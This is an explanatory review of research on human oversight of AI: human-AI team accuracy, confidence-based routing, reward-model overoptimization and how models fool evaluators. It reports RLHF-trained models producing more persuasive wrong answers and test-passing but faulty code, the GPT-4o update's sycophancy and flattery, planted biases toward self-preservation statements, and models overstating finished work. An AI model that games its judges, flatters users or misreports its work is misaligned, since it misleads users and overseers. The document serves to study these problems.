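The gain is k × (c − m), where k is the share of questions to which people think they know the answer, c is how often people are right on those questions, and m is how often the model is right on them. In the first column, the gain is 0.4 × (1 − 0.65), or 14 points. If people are right on only 90% of the questions they feel sure about, and the model is right on all of them, the result is 0.4 × (0.9 − 1), a loss of 4 points.

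The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the MMLU result. People who scored 57.2% alone could have known about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. The model was also right 57.2% of the time when asked each question directly, so people who took its answer instead of guessing would score about 76%. With the model's best accuracy, 65.6%, they would score about 80%. The actual score was 75.4%. This calculation assumes that the model did equally well on the questions people knew and the ones they didn't, which makes these estimates too high, but it shows that most of the improvement could have come from deferring to the model.

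Deferring is worse for training than it looks from the accuracy figures. A labeler who defers approves every mistake the model makes on questions the labeler can't answer. The labels may be 79% correct overall, but they contain no information about those mistakes, and hiring more labelers with the same knowledge wouldn't add any.

The QuALITY result is harder to explain in this way. People who haven't read a story can't know the answers, and the length of the conversation had no relationship with accuracy in either dataset. Yet they beat the model by 10 points. Their notes suggest that they asked the assistant for a quotation from the story, or for a distinctive term such as "radium gun", and searched the text for it. They could check a quotation in a few seconds even when they couldn't have answered the question in five minutes. So the finding that people can help a model that knows more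 than they do may well hold where the model can give them something to look up.

### Questions on which people know almost nothing

Recchia and colleagues next ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and got 55% right, barely better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

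The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model, asked directly, would answer exactly three correctly. Someone who always accepted its direct answer would score 75%, compared with 50% for always agreeing with the single adviser in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The 75% baseline is harder to beat and more realistic, since people tend to consult a model because it is usually right.

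| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who first read the model's arguments for both answers, then questioned it | 73% |

People who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model did alone (p = 0.003). Those who also read arguments for both sides did not differ significantly from the model (p = 0.37), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Telling half of the participants that good questioning could earn them a £6 bonus had no significant effect.

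Across both groups, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. But their overall accuracy was only 71%, which means they also got roughly 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. They overruled the model fairly often, and were wrong more often than right when they did.

Some of the 72 successes were also luck, since in 20 of them the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Those 40 are examples of people overseeing a model that knew more than they did, though catching contradictions would not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

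The arguments for both sides may have had one benefit. In an unplanned analysis, people who read them were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). This is worth testing again because those are the cases where oversight matters.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

People can check little in seven minutes with a chatbot, so the main experiment gave participants more time and internet access. The 106 participants were UK freelancers who had already done a trial version of the task. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on similar topics for $17.50 a question.

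For each question, participants first gave the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and updated their probabilities. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any other AI system, and updated their probabilities again. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer to that question.

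GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. People with the research questions got 73% right and people without them got 74%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.19). For these 48 questions, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1, so the research questions could not have helped much. In the first of two waves of participants, people with the research questions did significantly worse (72% against 74%). The researchers then changed the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers, and in the second wave people with the research questions did not do significantly worse.

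The most worrying result is that participants in both groups were, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. Several wrote that they had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing and concluded that it must be right, which may explain the increase. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

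Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but only weak evidence if the person would probably have missed the problem anyway. Suppose someone starts out 75% confident in the model's answer, and that a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. When the model's answer is wrong, this is how confident a perfectly rational person should be after the search:

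| Result of the search | How often, if the answer is wrong | Confidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing against the answer | 80% | 78% |
| Something against it | 20% | 43% |
| Average | | 71% |

An expert who would notice the problem in 90% of wrong answers could reasonably be 97% confident after finding nothing, but a non-expert should move only from 75% to 78%. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall, because the occasional contradiction should lower it more than the many searches that find nothing raise it. The participants' confidence rose instead, which supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve questions, and the information that is easiest to find on those questions may itself be misleading.

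Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches, without GPT-4's answers. They got 73% right, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. People who had seen the model's answers mostly scored close to the model's own 75%, as expected if they largely followed it. This is only weak evidence that seeing the answer first makes the weakest researchers better and the strongest ones worse, because the web-only group had just ten people and they were not randomly assigned.

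Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple protocols and settings they tested, and are little evidence about whether better oversight methods could work. All the questions had two possible answers, and the researchers expect confirmation bias could be weaker with expert judges or easier material. The help was also mediocre. Experts reviewed GPT-4's research questions for the twelve wrong answers and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

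Still, the researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than by just reading a frontier model's answer and reasoning. They recommend the latter as the baseline for future studies. This seems right, because an experiment that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can show a large gain even if everyone would have done better by copying the model.

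### Human-AI teams in general

Researchers studying medical diagnosis, fraud and other decisions have found the same problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

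The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The clearest example comes from a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
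| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

Most of these experiments used older, specialized AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 results included the AI working alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage.

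The two analyses are good evidence that the general pattern holds when the technology changes. But the pattern describes averages, and results varied enormously between experiments in both analyses. Comparing a team with the better of its two members also makes teams look slightly worse than they are when the members perform about equally well, because chance then determines which one counts as better.

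The analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its suggestions made no significant difference, while in the newer data explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Division of labour looks more promising. In the newer data, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better by both measures. This is a correlation across very different experiments, but some recent studies of oversight have tested the idea directly.

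### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check whether 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. Taking the majority view of several people raised human accuracy to 80.6%, still well below the AI's.

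The researchers then used the AI's confidence to choose which sentences needed a person. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human ratings for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is the defer-if-unsure rule in reverse, and the same formula gives the gain. People handled 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI, which adds about 1.6 points to overall accuracy.

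Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its conclusions, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose when the AI's own verdict was right and did not fall when it was wrong. Showing people the verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence led them to follow it too often when it was wrong, and did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

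With evidence-only help, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the last 2 points probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Evidence was the only one of the nine kinds of help that significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.023), but with nine attempts, one such result could easily be luck. In a later round, after the raters had become more skilled, evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The improvement from sending people the doubtful cases held up better, with the combined system at 90.3% in that round.

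The method depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and on people doing better than the AI in those cases. The researchers chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the true gain may be a little smaller.

Later work has found this hard to repeat on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and some of them saw its two most likely answers. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight safety-related datasets. People and models made different enough mistakes that combining them well could have helped considerably,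 but the methods the researchers tried added little on average to the better of the two. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

This last result suggests that reviewers' overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers, and reviewers working alone judge 70 of the 90 correctly and catch 5 of the 10 errors, so their accuracy is 75%. With assistance, they judge 88 of the 90 correctly but catch only 2 errors. Their accuracy rises to 90%, but they are less than half as useful for catching the model's errors.

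### When the person has something to check against

Assistance has worked better in some legal work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, met a series of requirements. Unassisted people did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but people using the assistant generally did better than the assistant alone. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

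This contradicts the meta-analyses, where people usually lower the performance of an AI that is better than they are. A likely reason is that each requirement is a narrow question that a reviewer can check against the documents, much as the QuALITY participants could search the story for a quotation. The critics that helped model judges on programming problems similarly gave the judge a specific claim to test. These studies did not vary how easy the checking was, so this explanation is a guess, but an experiment could test it by giving people the same questions with and without the source documents.

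Checking the work of AI agents is harder because there is so much of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people looking for errors in records of an agent's actions. With the usual long lists of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that mattered. A new display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. A company that judged the display only by speed or user satisfaction would have concluded that it improved oversight.

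Another approach is to ask people what they want before the model starts work, so that they have less to check afterwards. Zhou, Xi and colleagues did this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. Their system breaks the request into many small decisions and offers options for each. The user picks one, or says they don't know or don't care. The researchers scored each finished specification by the share of the user's intended requirements it satisfied.

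With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554, a relative improvement of 54%. The model scored 0.464 with no conversation, which was better than after an ordinary one, so the improvement over letting the model write the document by itself was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was less than 4%.

Nearly all of these users were simulated by a language model that had the full list of intended requirements. The only human tester, a non-expert, worked through ten cases using requirements that the researchers supplied, and the scores rose as the tester answered more questions. But the tester had a list of what to ask for, and a real customer may not know what they want until they see the website.

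## Training hard against imperfect human judgments

One mistaken approval from someone who can't check an answer does little harm, but such mistakes matter more when a company trains a model on many such judgments. Training searches for outputs that score well, and some score well only because the judge is wrong about them. A longer search finds more of these, so an error that nobody notices in a one-hour study can determine the result of large-scale training. The positive reward cycles in the dog experiments are a small-scale precedent, since the trainers' extra praise did no harm until an algorithm maximized it.

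### Choosing the best of many

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and a company keeps the highest-scoring one. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. In the simplest case, quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

With 2 candidates, the winner's score averages about 0.8, of which 0.4 is error. With 1,000 candidates it averages about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error. The winner therefore looks much better than it is, but its true quality has also risen from 0.4 to 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for errors of this kind:

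expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, half of the score is error, however many candidates there are. A perfect judge would have picked an answer with a quality of about 3.2 from the 1,000, so the noisy judge still gets about 70% of the possible benefit.

True quality keeps rising because very large errors are rare on a bell curve. A score of 5 is about 500 times as likely to come from a quality of 2.5 and an error of 2.5 as from average quality and an error of 5. This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than on a bell curve. If errors of 5 were a quarter as common as errors of 2.5, the second combination would be nearly six times as likely as the first, and searching harder would mostly find larger errors.

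Systematic errors can have the same effect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of average quality but gets a score of 10 because it contains something that always fools the judge, such as an invented citation.

| Candidates | True quality of the winner with random errors only | Chance that some answer fools the judge | True quality of the winner with the systematic error added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
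| 2 | 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A study with ten candidates per question would find almost no difference between the two judges. With 10,000 candidates, one judge is very useful and the other is no better than picking an answer at random.

The damage also depends on which outputs the judge overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small model where the average true reward starts at 0.31. When the errors favour rare, bad outputs, selection first raises the true reward to 0.68 and then drives it towards 0.10. When the largest error is the same size but favours an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. The first case is more dangerous for anyone relying on a short study, because the true reward rises at first. *Chasing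 the Tail* (2025) describes the same pattern for reward models that score the highest-quality outputs inaccurately, where performance can look acceptable under light optimization and then collapse.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in language models. Human labels for so many measurements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized against the smaller models. The score from the gold model rose at first and later fell.

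They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was

gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors offset that improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to zero when d is 5. For reinforcement learning, the d inside the brackets becomes log d.

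Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but 180 preferences were enough in the delivery game. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in InstructGPT, had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

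Later work has found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve over-optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists it in RLHF, DPO and selection among finished outputs, and concludes that it isn't specific to one training procedure.

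Replacing the learned reward model with a rubric (a list of criteria for grading each answer) doesn't remove the problem either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model's true score on a medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined while the score it was trained to raise climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Training against an imperfect reward doesn't always improve true quality, even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of correctness stayed near zero throughout.

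### How much random noise training can tolerate

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(p × M))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is below log(p × M), more training can still help. Once K passes log(p × M), the comparisons can't support further gains, and more training risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In best-of-n sampling, a company with twice as many comparisons can therefore safely choose among roughly twice as many answers.

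More data helps little. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels by having the gold model choose according to the logistic formula instead of always picking the better answer, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The gain still grew with the square root of log M, though the fit was slightly looser. They suggest that noisy labels may need more data before the pattern becomes clear.

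This is good evidence that training can cope with a lot of random error, but the errors were of a kind that is easier to handle. They were independent of each other and more common when two answers were close in quality. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers that the original model had already written, so they did not test what happens when training produces new kinds of answers.

Both studies treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out over-optimization caused by labels that differ from what people really want. Studying such labeling errors requires human judges and an independent answer key.

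### Models that learn to persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork to check answers about long passages, and 10 computer science and engineering students to check programs. The Upwork workers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them.

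| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted before RLHF | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

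Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing.

Before RLHF, the model often defended wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

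Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results. Evaluators also spent about as much time as before. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

The main objection concerns the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the stories short before passing them to the model. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score how plausible an argument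 sounded.

They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. According to a longer version of the post, they then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

This doesn't show which change fixed the problem. When the critics cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern did not return. The critics tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

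In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that the missing story was meant to represent people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable, since many labelers are in that position. But the original paper presented its training as standard and mentioned neither choice, so it is a poor guide to how often well-run training has this effect.

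The programming result is less affected. The code also cut about a third of the programming prompts, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the programming result comes from only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). The study is good evidence that training can make wrong outputs more persuasive when the reward can't detect the errors, but its percentages probably don't apply to current systems.

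### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A clearer case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

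The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights given to different reward signals can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the main signal but 2 points above it in user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

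OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. The A/B test partly relied on the same kind of thumbs-up data used in training, so it couldn't reveal whether users were rewarding the wrong thing.

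OpenAI's account describes its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings. The account is still some of the best evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt Wen's results, accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. They think feedback from paid labelers may be different.

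OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release. There is less evidence about later models. The forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* says that current frontier models oversell their work and claim to have finished before they have. This suggests that models still learn to look better than they are, but it is one person's impression and doesn't show whether sycophancy has become more or less common since 2025.

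### How training amplifies a small bias

Training can also turn a slight preference among labelers into a strong habit. Suppose two answers are equally good but labelers choose the longer one 55% of the time. The logistic formula gives long answers a lead of 0.2. In the idealized version of training that Aouad and colleagues used, the effect is

new odds of a long answer = old odds × e^(lead / penalty)

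The penalty sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original version. If the model originally wrote long and short answers equally often, a penalty of 1 leads to 55% long answers, the same share that labelers chose. With the same labeler bias, a penalty of 0.2 leads to 73%, and a penalty of 0.05 leads to 98%.

Training on preference judgments can amplify a bias that the labelers don't share. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a language model to link a harmless bias to quality. When a prompt contained "can you", the model tended to write either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a bad answer that didn't. The researchers then trained the model on GPT-4.1's choices between these answers, and the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

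When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer GPT-4.1 preferred, so the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word as well as for quality.

In a check of the labeling step, 20 people recruited through Prolific each picked the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. In 36.05% of cases, the best answer mentioned "AI" and the worst did not, while the reverse happened in 1.31%. A gap this large is very unlikely to come from the habits of a few participants. It confirms that human labels would contain the same pattern, but the models in the main experiments were trained on GPT-4.1's labels instead.

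In one test, the effect appeared when only 5% of the comparisons linked the word "AI" to the better answer. It also occurred with brand promotion, political propaganda and statements favouring self-preservation. But the bias did not grow when answers with and without "AI" were about equally good.

Hahm and colleagues planted the bias themselves, so they leave open whether this happens in ordinary training. The strong link between the word "AI" and quality was artificial, because the answers without the word were often harmful or useless. A weaker link still raised the share of biased answers from 11.0% to 33.2% when the reward model picked the best of 16. Ordinary training data could easily contain such links. For example, careful writers might produce answers that are both more accurate and longer.

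### Which findings about noisy feedback still hold

Several small studies suggest that agents can learn well from imperfect feedback. In Christiano and colleagues' study, simulated robots trained on human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. In Erskine and colleagues' experiments, agents coped with deliberately unreliable trainers.

This should still hold for errors that are random and independent. Some of the inconsistent labels from people with no real preference are errors of this kind, which mostly cancel out in a large dataset. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that even a third of the labels can be wrong in this way without changing the basic pattern. But random errors can still hurt performance. Both algorithms in the B-Pref tests often did badly with simulated teachers that gave wrong answers.

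The finding should not be extended to errors that labelers share. A majority vote corrects most random mistakes, but if every labeler accepts the same invented citation as real, the majority is wrong every time. More labels then only make the reward model more confident in the error.

A judge can be highly accurate on ordinary outputs and still have this problem. In the earlier example, only one answer in 1,000 fooled the judge. A check of 200 random answers would miss the problem 82% of the time, but a search through 10,000 would almost certainly find it. Testing the judge on the highest-scoring outputs after training makes more sense, because the system will produce those.

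Christiano and colleagues' advice to keep collecting fresh comparisons holds up better. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final quality. People can then mark down outputs that exploited the previous reward model, but only if they recognize the problem. Fresh comparisons therefore help much more with the reward model's mistakes than with people's own. When Hahm and colleagues tried this method on the planted bias, they needed five rounds to suppress it substantially, and quality improved less as a result.

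A successful short experiment shows that the feedback was good enough for that amount of training. Researchers using toy tasks could learn much more by continuing to train after the agent seems to have succeeded, and plotting the true score against the learned reward. Most requests to a language model have no true score, so a company running the same test would need judgments from experts with more time, or another measure not used in training.
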